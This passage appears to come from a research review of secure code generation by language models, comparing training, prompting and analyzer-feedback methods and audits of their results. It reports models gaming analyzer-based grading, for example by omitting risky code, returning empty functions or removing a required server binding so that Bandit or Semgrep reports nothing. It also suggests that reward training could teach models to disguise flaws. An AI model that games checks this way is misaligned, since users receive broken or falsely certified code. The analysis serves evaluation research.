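A better test would take little extra work, since the analyzers are already part of the pipeline. Researchers could scan the vulnerable programs too, and drop every example in which either tool reports a tested CWE. They could then grade the model's code only on findings in those classes and on functional tests. Until someone does this, DiSCo's result is good evidence that broad training reduces CodeQL and Bandit findings on new tasks, but weak evidence that the training transfers to new weaknesses.

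Training on many weakness classes can also leave a model weaker on one of them. SafeCoder eliminated SQL injection from StarCoder2's programs on these benchmarks, while the model trained on all of DiSCo still produced some. About a fifth of SafeCoder's training pairs concern SQL injection, whereas DiSCo has an average of 23 examples per CWE. DiSCo did far better on most other classes. Across the four models that Saqib and colleagues tested, SafeCoder lowered the share of insecure programs on SecurityEval by an average of only five points, and it made three of the four models worse on LLMSecEval.

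HexaCoder (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) also relies on synthetic data, created with feedback from a verifier. Its training pairs could contain unlabeled repairs for the same reason as DiSCo's, so a held-out test of HexaCoder would need to filter the data by what the programs contain as well as by their CWE labels.

### Guidelines instead of training

Fixes can also help a model that never trains on them. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarize 704 of SafeCoder's Python, C and C++ fixes as guidelines, with one set for each CWE. For each task, the model writes a draft and lists ways the code could be vulnerable. RESCUE compares these with its stored fixes and adds the closest example and its guidelines to the prompt. The model then writes the final program.

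The main benchmark, CodeGuard+, checks security with CodeQL and function with unit tests. It includes 15 CWEs in Python and seven in C and C++ that are missing from RESCUE's fixes, again counted by CWE number. For those classes, RESCUE can retrieve only advice about some other weakness, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Any help it gives there has to come from a repair that both weaknesses share or from a general reminder to be careful.

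Shi and Zhang also trained three of their models with SafeCoder, using much the same fixes that RESCUE uses. Over seen and unseen classes together, RESCUE raised the share of programs that passed both CodeQL and the unit tests by an average of 7.3 points, and SafeCoder raised it by 1.5. Most of the difference came from the unit tests, where SafeCoder's training lowered the pass rate by 7.9 points. The pass rate under CodeQL alone rose by similar amounts, 8.2 points with RESCUE and 7.3 with SafeCoder. RESCUE also raised the joint pass rate by 5 to 13 points for three models on CWEval's Python and C/C++ tasks, which CodeQL does not grade.

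*SecureForge* (2026) also changes the prompt, but uses an analyzer to do it. The toolkit writes harmless-looking tasks that tend to elicit a chosen CWE, collects a model's answers and scans them with Semgrep or, optionally, CodeQL. It then improves the prompt with GEPA, an optimizer that uses a language model to propose revisions and keeps the best-scoring ones. The user sets both the CWEs and the analyzer on the command line. A researcher could therefore optimize a prompt against Semgrep on injection flaws, then use CodeQL to check the resulting code for cryptography flaws. This would hold out both the analyzer and a whole family of weaknesses in one experiment.

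## Published methods graded again with other tools: two audits and a two-analyzer check

Most of the gains described so far come from teams that tested their own methods. Two outside teams have since rerun published methods and graded the code with tools that the original papers did not use. A third study, on a technique called model editing, checked its own CodeQL results with a second analyzer and by hand.

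Only some of these methods learned from an analyzer. *PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) is the clearest case, since it rewrites a prompt until Bandit reports nothing. SafeCoder is a partial case, because CodeQL selected just over a third of its training pairs. SVEN and the edited models learned from security fixes that people had checked. CodeGuard+, the method published with the benchmark of the same name, involves no training and steers the model's choice of tokens as the model writes. If SVEN or CodeGuard+ does badly under a new grader, the method or its original test was weak, because neither method had a training analyzer to overfit to.

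### Three analyzers and unit tests on the same programs

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) applied SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec to open models with up to 16 billion parameters. They also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models wrote programs for 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SeCodePLT. A language model wrote the unit tests for the SeCodePLT tasks from their reference solutions. The study checked each program with three analyzers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) and ran the unit tests on the same program. The original evaluations of SVEN and SafeCoder used separate sets of tasks for security and function.

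CodeQL accepted nearly 100% of the programs from every model, including unmodified ones, so it could not show an improvement. Bearer and Bandit accepted roughly 25 percentage points fewer for most models on BigCodeBench. With SafeCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 98.8% under CodeQL, 74.8% under Bandit and 65.4% under Bearer. The unmodified model scored about the same as the SafeCoder version under Bandit and Bearer, so SafeCoder's training made no visible difference on these tasks. Dai and colleagues reproduced the published CodeQL results on the original tasks, so SafeCoder's gain was real there but did not carry over to ordinary programming tasks and other analyzers.

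CodeQL's near-perfect scores are probably because most of these tasks ask for a single function that takes its inputs as parameters. The data-flow rules may therefore have no source, such as a web request, to trace data from.

To see which analyzer was right, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN. They report inspecting 44, but their published counts add up to 42, and half of those were vulnerable.

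| Grader | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

The three analyzers together caught at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, and that many only if no two of them caught the same program. At least a third were missed by all three. The two language models were no better as judges, since Llama flagged every program and Qwen flagged nearly every one. In one case, Qwen reported that a program leaked secrets through its log, although the program had no log.

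### A flaw that CodeQL missed and a program that does nothing

One task asks for a function that runs a backup script and records the result. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with CodeGuard+ applied, wrote a program that works roughly like this:

```python
def run_backup(script_name, log_file):
    if not os.path.isfile(script_name):
        raise FileNotFoundError(script_name)
    result = subprocess.run(["bash", script_name])
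    write_log(log_file, result.returncode)
```

Passing the command as a list is the standard fix for command injection, but here `bash` runs whatever the file contains, so an attacker who can choose or write to the file can run any command. Dai and colleagues classify this as CWE-78, but CodeQL reported nothing under either its default or extended rules.

CodeQL's lack of a warning is easier to defend than they suggest. The task requires a function that runs a script supplied by the caller. This is harmless if only an administrator can call the function, but a serious vulnerability if a web page passes a visitor's input to it. A careful programmer might accept only scripts from a fixed folder, but the task doesn't specify one.

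Their second example shows the opposite error. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to create a set of files, write a random number in each and return to the start of the file. A simplified version of its answer is:

```python
import os
import random

def create_files(directory, n):
    os.makedirs(directory, exist_ok=True)
    for i in range(n):
        with open(os.path.join(directory, f"{i}.txt"), "w") as f:
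            f.write(str(random.randint(0, 9)))
            f.seek(0)
```

The original program passed every unit test but never checked the folder name, so a caller could make it write outside the intended folder (path traversal, CWE-22). With CodeGuard+ applied, the model produced only the imports and the line that declares the function. Without the unit tests, this change would count as a security improvement.

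Dai and colleagues examined the BigCodeBench tasks on which using a security method with DeepSeek-Coder turned a working but vulnerable program into one that passed the analyzers but no longer worked. The model had left out the risky code in 52 of 69 such cases with SVEN, 12 of 20 with SafeCoder and 58 of 63 with PromSec. In another five of the SafeCoder cases, the program was still vulnerable and all three analyzers had missed the flaw.

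The strictest score counts a program only if it passes every unit test and none of the three analyzers reports anything. SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec lowered this score on BigCodeBench. CodeGuard+ clearly raised it there for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. CodeGuard+ had an unusual advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints from the analyzers' findings on the unmodified model's code. The SeCodePLT results are less informative because even GPT-4o passed all the unit tests on only 8.7% of the tasks, which leaves little room for a method to lower or raise the score.

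### PromSec and its target, Bandit

PromSec leaves the code model's weights alone and searches for a better prompt. Its objective is

p* = argmin [α·k(c) + β·d(c, c₀)]

where c is the program that prompt p produces, k(c) is the number of CWEs that the analyzer finds in it, and d(c, c₀) measures how far its behavior has moved from that of the original program c₀. For Python the analyzer is Bandit. When Bandit finds something, a small neural network edits a graph of the program's structure, and PromSec turns the edited graph back into code. The language model then writes a prompt that could have produced this code, and answers its own prompt. The loop ends when Bandit is silent or after a fixed number of rounds, 20 in the main experiments. Bandit's counts also supplied part of the loss that trained the network.

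Nazzal and Khreishah report that PromSec removed most of Bandit's findings from 100 test programs. To measure how well the programs' function was preserved, they relied mainly on the similarity of program graphs. For 20 specially prepared programs, they also ran the old and new versions on random inputs, and all 20 behaved as before. A simpler baseline tried several repair prompts in each round and kept the version with the fewest findings. Its versions of all 20 programs also passed Bandit, but only five behaved as before. Choosing programs by their Bandit count can evidently break code even without training.

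They also tested weakness classes left out of the network's training, including SQL injection and command injection, and found only slightly worse results. However, Bandit still reported those classes during the test, and the loop ran until the reports disappeared, so the method as a whole was still optimizing against them.

In the audit by Dai and colleagues, PromSec had mixed results with the other graders. The table shows the percentage of BigCodeBench programs that passed each check without and with PromSec.

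| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (PromSec's target) | 75.4 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 74.5 |
| Bearer | 64.5 → 73.3 | 64.0 → 68.6 |
| CodeQL | 99.0 → 99.1 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| All unit tests | 50.8 → 31.7 | 60.4 → 46.2 |
| Unit tests and all three analyzers | 32.2 → 24.5 | 37.7 → 35.6 |

For GPT-3.5, the gain under Bearer was almost as large as the gain under Bandit. But the share of working programs fell by 19 points, which weakens the evidence that PromSec had learned more than Bandit's rules, since a program that omits a risky operation can pass both analyzers. PromSec also missed its own target. It loops until Bandit reports no issues, so its score under Bandit should be close to 100%, but for GPT-4o the score did not rise at all.

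Besides deleting code, PromSec seems to have produced a fair number of new programs that were both working and clean, especially with GPT-4o, the stronger model, but it broke even more. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o started with 430 programs that passed everything. With PromSec, at least 74 of those tasks lost their passing program, yet the final total was 406, so at least 50 other tasks must have gained one. For GPT-3.5, at least 121 tasks lost a passing program and at least 33 gained one. Some of these changes are probably chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

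With PromSec, the open models DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral improved under Bandit but got worse under Bearer on the SeCodePLT tasks. This is the best sign that PromSec fitted Bandit's rules in particular. One would expect this result if the prompts led the models away from code that Bandit flags and toward code that only Bearer flags. Either hiding a flaw from Bandit or replacing one weakness with another could have this effect.

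A summary of the audit in *Poster* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) highlights that PromSec made as many as 24.39% of secure programs insecure. That figure comes from DeepSeek-Coder on the SeCodePLT tasks. The published percentages fit a total of only 41 programs, so 24.39% represents ten programs. The averages over all models and methods were much lower, at 4.1% on BigCodeBench and 6.9% on the SeCodePLT tasks.

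Nazzal and Khreishah conceded two of these points before either audit. They acknowledge that static analyzers have limited coverage, and say that running programs on test inputs checks function more accurately than graph similarity does. They had not run such tests at scale because doing so takes a lot of manual work.

### Stricter tests and altered prompts

The second audit, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, by a team at the University of Luxembourg, tests SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec with a new grader and new prompts. The grader is CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests that check both function and security. The team used a language model to rewrite the text around the code in each prompt, for example in the style of a beginner's question or with misleading security advice. The table gives the percentage of expected programs that each grader accepted, with missing answers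 counted as failures.

| Prompt and grader | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Original, Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Original, GPT-4o as judge | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Original, unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Beginner's question, unit tests | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Misleading advice, unit tests | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The stricter grader caused most of the fall. SafeCoder lost 62 points when the grader changed from CodeQL to the unit tests, and at most another two when the prompts changed. PromSec lost 67 points when the grader changed from Bandit to the unit tests, and another 9 or 10 with the altered prompts. That second loss was smaller, but it was about two-thirds to three-quarters of what PromSec had left.

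The Luxembourg team concludes that static analyzers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. That comparison is unfair because the tests also require working code. With SafeCoder, 27% of the expected programs were missing and 37% did not run. Many that did run may have failed because they gave wrong answers. The factor reflects how rarely these models wrote working code much more than how many flaws CodeQL missed.

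The team also did not test the same models without the security methods, so the low scores can't show whether the methods helped or harmed. SVEN's low score may be due in large part to its old base model. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, CodeGen-2.7B solved 14.0% at the first attempt without SVEN and 11.7% with it. The columns can't be used to rank the methods either, because SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama and PromSec on GPT-3.5. Members of the same team, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), similarly argue in *Position* that differences in datasets and analyzers across the field make the reported gains impossible to compare.

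The audit's "consensus" score is also unreliable. It is supposed to count only programs that every grader accepts, including the unit tests, so it can't be higher than the unit-test pass rate. For PromSec, however, the consensus score is 15.5% and the unit-test pass rate is 13.3%. The separate scores are therefore safer to use.

PromSec had the highest share of programs that did not run, at 60%, and two examples suggest why. One task asked for a function that reads data from a web request. PromSec's version treated the request as a dictionary and crashed, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. Another task asked for a function named `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a script that generates a sound key but never defines the function, so the test could not call it. Each round of PromSec replaces the user's prompt with one that the model infers from code, so a required name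 can easily be lost. A programmer could fix the second program in a minute, so a program that fails these tests can still be useful.

The team also repeated PromSec's original evaluation, with Bandit as the grader. PromSec scored 88% on the normal inputs, and every alteration, even irrelevant additions to the code, raised the score to between 90% and 98%. The team attributes the increase to harder inputs triggering more rounds of repair. If so, the Bandit score partly reflects the number of repair rounds. With CodeSecEval's tests as the grader, altered prompts lowered the score.

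### Model editing under CodeQL and SonarQube

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a specific behavior. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (August 2026) applied it to 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from SVEN's data. The study's own method, SafeEdit, edits the model and then trains it on ordinary coding tasks, with a penalty that keeps the edited weights near their new values. The main competing method, CoSec, uses a second model trained on security fixes to influence each choice of token. Neither method was built using CodeQL, so the study can show whether a ranking based on CodeQL still holds under a stricter test, but not whether a model learned CodeQL's rules.

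For that test, the researchers used the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which has 91 tasks covering 34 CWEs. A program had to pass its unit tests and have no findings from CodeQL or SonarQube, another widely used analyzer. The table shows percentages averaged over eight open models. The first row comes from the study's original tasks at the highest sampling temperature it used.

| Grader | Unmodified | CoSec | SafeEdit |
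|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 69.1 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| CodeQL, SonarQube and unit tests | 44.3 | 36.6 | 50.3 |

SafeEdit still ranked first, and on the stricter test it beat the unmodified model in all eight cases. CoSec dropped from slightly above the unmodified models to well below them because only 63% of its programs passed the unit tests, compared with 76% for the unmodified models. SonarQube did not cause the drop, since 58% of working programs passed both analyzers with or without CoSec. With SafeEdit, 63% of working programs passed both.

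The ranking therefore held only in part, and the stricter test did not include the most doubtful method, DINM, which is another editing method. DINM had the largest average gain under CodeQL on the trained weakness classes, but it cut the share of HumanEval tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved at the first attempt from 38% to 24%. A grader that requires working code would probably have ranked DINM lower.

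The researchers inspected 40 programs by hand, 20 that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. They disagreed with CodeQL on three: one was a false alarm about a text buffer that was large enough, and two had flaws that CodeQL missed. One published example of such a miss is a program that uses newly requested memory without checking that the request succeeded. The researchers calculate from these counts that CodeQL catches 90.5% of flaws, but this is too high for the whole study, because CodeQL passed many more programs than it flagged. If it passed 70 programs in 100 and a tenth of those were flawed, as in the sample, it would catch about 80%.

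That is still far better than the two of 21 that CodeQL caught in the sample from Dai and colleagues, whose tasks were not written with CodeQL's rules in mind.

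## Analyzer feedback without training: what the findings alone can teach

A model can receive an analyzer's findings while it writes a program, with no change to its weights. Experiments that do this show how often removing a finding makes the program secure, which gives a rough limit on what a model could learn from a reward based on the same findings. Training could exceed that limit because a trained model may apply a repair to code the analyzer would never flag, while feedback has no effect until the analyzer reports a finding.

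### Steering a model in the middle of a program

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, call their main method Steering. Semgrep checks the code each time the model finishes a line, provided the code so far parses. When Semgrep reports a finding, the software running the model stops it, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the finding to the end of the prompt. The added text contains the rule's name, its CWE, Semgrep's message and a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt instructs the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. The model then continues from the last remaining line.

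Suppose the task is a calculator and the model writes `return eval(expression)`, which would run any Python code a user typed. Semgrep flags the call, the harness deletes the line, and the model rewrites that part with the warning in its context. If Semgrep reports the same finding again, the harness deletes the whole program so that the model can change an earlier choice, such as an import. After at most five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with Semgrep switched off.

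Lunghi and colleagues compared Steering with several other methods. Comment inserts only Semgrep's message into the code, as a comment. In FDSP, the model proposes several fixes for a finished program and keeps revising it until Bandit reports nothing; a second version uses Semgrep instead. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own code without any analyzer. They ran these methods on two older Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and on the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

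### How much insecure code the analyzers flag

For each benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues used a separate security oracle (a source of verdicts they treated as the truth) so that the analyzers that gave the feedback did not also grade the programs. The last column of the table gives the range, over the three models, of the analyzers' recall on working but insecure programs written without guidance.

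| Benchmark | Python tasks | Security oracle | Insecure working programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | 4.2–5.6% |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server | 32.4–87.5% |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model as judge | 80.0–93.8% |

SecEvalPlus is the part of CodeSecEval in which models write code from a description. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only about one in twenty of these insecure programs. Even a method that repaired every flagged program perfectly would leave more than 94% of the insecure ones unchanged, and no method improved significantly on this benchmark. A reward based on the same two analyzers would also have little effect, because the security term in GRPO matters only when programs for the same task receive different verdicts, and the analyzers would pass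 nearly every program on SecEvalPlus.

RiskyPy's recall is high because it includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. BaxBench lies in between, although its top figure comes from a model that produced only 12 working programs.

Recall also doesn't count the secure programs that the analyzers flag. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged working programs and 41.0% of all its working programs, so a finding did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. On RiskyPy, the judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure.

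### Twelve gains under the analyzers and two under the oracle

RiskyPy is the benchmark most favorable to analyzer feedback. Testing Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP on three models each gives 12 comparisons with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and had no findings rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. The table gives the results for Steering, in percent of all programs.

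| Model | Works | Works, no findings | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 72.6 → 57.5 | 17.8 → 39.7 | 31.5 → 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6 → 62.6 | 19.2 → 44.3 | 34.7 → 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3 → 82.2 | 10.0 → 57.1 | 52.5 → 64.4 |

With only 73 tasks, a comparison can miss a modest gain, and the Semgrep version of FDSP added 9.1 points for DeepSeek without reaching significance. But the small sample alone doesn't explain the Qwen models' poor results. Under the judge, six of the eight were losses, one was zero and the best was a gain of half a point.

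Lunghi and colleagues suggest that working against an analyzer can sometimes make flaws less visible without fixing them. False alarms probably explain more of the difference. DeepSeek wrote 219 programs in three unguided runs, and the published percentages imply these counts for the 211 that worked:

| | Flagged | No findings |
|---|---|---|
| Judged secure | 99 | 16 |
| Judged insecure | 90 | 6 |

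Suppose a perfect programmer had removed every finding, fixed every flagged program that was insecure and broken nothing. The share of working programs without findings would have risen by 86 points, from 22 programs to 211, and the share of secure working programs by 41 points, from 115 to 205. Counting findings would have overstated the gain in security about twofold, even with no flaws hidden from the analyzers, because 99 of the flagged programs were already secure.

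Under Steering, the analyzers' measure rose 47.0 points, about four times the 11.9-point rise in the judge's measure, and broken programs account for much of the remaining difference. The analyzers' measure already counts a secure program with a false alarm as a failure, so breaking that program lowers only the judge's measure. Steering reduced working but insecure programs from 96 to 39, but secure working programs rose by only 26 because 31 fewer programs worked.

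Disguised flaws were uncommon by comparison. On RiskyPy, Steering removed a finding but left a working, insecure program in 8.6% to 12.1% of cases, where a case is one rule interrupting one program. These rates are upper limits, because the remaining weakness may be unrelated to the rule. A model that reads an explanation of the flaw is unlikely to disguise it, but reinforcement learning rewards any code that passes, so disguises could become more common there.

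It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's improvement came from the findings. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyzer, almost the same as Steering's 64.4%. The findings mainly reduced the tokens needed, since Self-Refine produced 18.3 times as many as unguided writing and Steering 1.7 times as many. Comment, which passes on Semgrep's message without GPT-5.2's recommendation, lowered the rate to 45.7%, though that drop was not significant. Comment also rolls back the code differently, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

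### Repairs that fit on one line

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted Steering, and the results depended on how much code a repair had to change. One rule flags Python's standard XML parser, which can be attacked through specially built files. The usual repair changes one import:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET    # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET   # repaired
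```

With DeepSeek, this rule led to a working and secure program in 30 of 99 cases and broke a working program in two. For the larger Qwen model, the figures were nine and six. Following the rule against `eval` takes more work because a calculator without `eval` needs its own parser. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke no working programs, while the larger Qwen model solved two of 63 and broke 23.

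The smaller Qwen model did no better than the larger one, so size made little difference within that family. DeepSeek is newer and comes from another developer, and the experiment can't show which of its advantages mattered. On the rule against passing command strings to a shell, even DeepSeek broke slightly more programs than it fixed. The standard repair is to pass a list of arguments instead, which fails if the program relies on a shell feature such as a pipe between two commands.

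### Bandit's findings fell too

Steering did not use Bandit, so Bandit's findings could have served as a held-out test. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 90.0% to 31.1%. The share that Semgrep flagged fell by exactly the same amount.

This agreement is weak evidence of wider improvement because the two analyzers share rules for `eval`, the unsafe `pickle` format, shell commands and XML parsing, which are the most common patterns in these benchmarks. A model that swaps its XML parser to fix a Semgrep finding also removes Bandit's.

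### A network binding that the task required

BaxBench asks for small web servers, and each one runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address. The task tells the model to make the server listen on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from outside. One Semgrep rule flags exactly that:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)     # required by the task
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)   # passes Semgrep
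```

The second version accepts connections only from inside the container, so no user can reach the server. The rule is sensible on a programmer's laptop, where the first version may expose an unfinished program to the local network, but here it contradicts the task. Lunghi and colleagues looked at 83 cases in which the rule interrupted a model that had produced a working server without guidance. In 79 of them, the model removed the required binding despite the instruction to put the task first.

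For DeepSeek, Steering cut the share of servers that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, and successful attacks fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of servers that both worked and resisted the attacks also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Attacks fail against servers that can't be reached, so a drop in successful attacks doesn't by itself show that the code is more secure.

The harness may be part of the cause. A model that correctly wrote the binding again would trigger another rollback, to the start of the program, and the warning would stay in the prompt. A model could still keep its code despite a warning. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes while it runs, which many RiskyPy tasks need, and DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those cases.

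Models don't defer to every mistaken warning. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models audit C and C++ functions with notes from an analyzer, some of them invented. False notes that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. But false notes that a check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. The network binding differs from the false alarms because Semgrep correctly reported the binding, so rereading the code could not refute the warning. To reject it, the model had to decide that the task justified the binding.

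Programmers face the same decision, and the analyzer's advice is sometimes wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a SonarQube warning about an unused field in a class. Deleting the field, as the documentation advises, breaks the program. A later version of SonarQube made an exception for that case. The paper's repair system therefore classifies each warning as real or false before fixing or suppressing it.

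A reward has no such step. Under REAL's formula with equal weights, a working server that keeps the binding and an unreachable one that drops it both get 0.5. If the reward is the product of the two scores, both servers get 0. A model would not learn to keep the binding from either formula, and the only fix is to remove the rule for tasks like this one.

### CodeQL feedback in a repair loop

Le and colleagues found a more encouraging result for static analysis when they tested FALCON as a source of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to the 119 tasks in CWEval and revised them for up to five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The model could not see CWEval's functional and security tests. The table shows the change from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

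| Feedback | Secure by its own verdict | Func-Sec@1 on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| A language model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests that a language model writes | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |

The gain from CodeQL's feedback was small, but it transferred in full to the hidden tests. The gain was slightly larger on those tests (eight programs) than by CodeQL's own verdict (six). Three of the eight were in Python, two each in Go and JavaScript, and one in C++. The 31 tasks in C showed no net change.

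The gain was probably small because CodeQL reported few problems. In a separate check against CWEval's labeled attacks, Le and colleagues found that CodeQL caught 34% of the violations and raised false alarms on 18% of the secure runs. Most insecure programs would therefore have passed through the loop unchanged, but the model also received few misleading requests.

The language model that read the code gave much worse advice. In the same check, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini in this role rejected about half of the secure cases. A coding model that receives such feedback keeps rewriting sound code. By the fifth round, the total number of tasks solved was unchanged, with six more solved in Python, four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go. When a language model wrote complete security tests, it also had to state the correct output, and its mistakes pushed the coding model toward the wrong behavior. Func-Sec@1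 in Go fell from 47% to 32%.

This partly contradicts the RiskyPy results, where most gains measured by the analyzers did not appear under the oracle. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. CodeQL follows data through a program, and Lunghi and colleagues could not use it because it is too slow to run after every line. GPT-5.4-mini also revised complete programs, so its input included the code a repair would affect. Finally, a gain of five points leaves less room for exaggeration than a gain of 47.

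### Extra attempts as an alternative explanation

A repair loop gives the model several attempts, which can help regardless of the feedback. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) controlled for this by comparing an analyzer loop with another method that also used four calls to the model. The loop gave the model up to three findings per round from Bandit and two other tools, and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the findings. The comparison method had the model write four separate programs and chose one using the visible tests and the same tools' findings. The table gives percentages.

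| Model | Programs with a security finding, one attempt → loop | CWEval, one attempt → loop | CWEval, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7 → 13.8 | 74.9 → 79.9 | 78.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9 → 16.1 | 45.0 → 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8 → 15.4 | 49.5 → 56.3 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7 → 16.5 | 47.3 → 52.7 | 50.4 |

The loop removed the findings from about two-thirds of the flagged programs. SonarQube counted the findings, but its count included Bandit's reports, so the grader overlapped with the feedback. On CWEval's tests, the loop gained five to eight points over a single attempt, close to CodeQL's gain of 6.7. The loop's lead over the best of four attempts was at most five points, within the margin of error for every model. On BaxBench, the best of four attempts did slightly better than the loop for three of the four models, again within the margin of error.

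So these models gained about as much when the analyzers only picked the best of their programs as when the models read the findings and revised. This suggests that the models gained little from the explanations in the findings that they would not have gained from more attempts. It doesn't show that the findings are useless, because both methods used the analyzers. Claude Opus 5.5 is far stronger than the models in the training experiments and showed the same pattern, so model weakness alone is less likely to be the cause.

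### An analyzer that only rejects edits

An analyzer can also act as a gate that blocks bad changes without explaining them, which is closer to a reward. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5-nano to revise secure programs ten times, for example to add features or make them faster. Without a gate, 11.5% of the programs ended with more serious Semgrep findings than they started with. When a gate rejected every edit that added findings, none did.

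Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the same programs for weaknesses that Semgrep's rules don't cover. It found more of them in the final version than in the first in 12.5% of the ungated programs and 20.8% of those gated by Semgrep. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan led the model to make bolder changes. But the percentages are consistent with 96 revision histories per method, so the difference would be 20 programs against 12, which could be due to chance. The figure was 22.9% with a gate that used only functional tests, and 12.5% with one that used both tests and Semgrep, the same as with no gate.

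One of their examples also shows how hard such losses are to judge. When asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that validated user input before a database query. The query was still parameterized, so SQL injection through it remained impossible, and Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. Whether the program became less secure depends on what else the deleted function checked.

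## What human reviewers find that analyzers do not

A reviewer who knows what a program is for could settle cases like the deleted validation function. Researchers can also use human verdicts to check the analyzers, if reviewers agree on what counts as secure.

### A manual review of 1,080 programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the programs for an earlier study, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one weakness class from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The model critiqued and revised its code before answering, because the earlier study found that this produced the most secure code.

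A doctoral student and a master's student reviewed the programs under a faculty expert. One of them read all 1,080 programs, and the other independently read one program per task. They judged only whether each program contained the weakness its task targets. They discussed disagreements, and the expert decided any that remained.

The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%, so on the totals alone Semgrep looks almost perfect. But Firouzi and Ghafari report that only 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels. Their precision and recall figures imply roughly these counts:

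| Human label | Semgrep flags | Semgrep passes | CodeQL flags | CodeQL passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (421) | 227 | 194 | 143 | 278 |
| Secure (659) | 210 | 449 | 71 | 588 |

Semgrep flags 437 programs, close to the true total of 421, because its 210 false alarms nearly offset its 194 misses. Nearly half of the programs it flags are therefore false alarms. The match rates calculated from the counts are about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which differ from the published rates and reverse their order. Neither set of rates is impressive, since a tool that passed every program would match the labels 61% of the time.

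The two tools also caught mostly the same flaws. Both flagged about 126 of the vulnerable programs, so CodeQL found only about 17 that Semgrep had missed, and neither tool flagged the remaining 42%. If a model trained against Semgrep fixed everything Semgrep reports but kept the other 194 flaws, CodeQL, as the held-out analyzer, would report about 17 of them.

### A missed redirect and a harmless command

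One program that GPT-4o often offered as secure, and that neither tool flagged, sends the visitor on to another web address. A regular expression should limit the destination to example.com. A simplified program with the same weakness is:

```python
url = request.args["url"]
if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
    return redirect(url)
```

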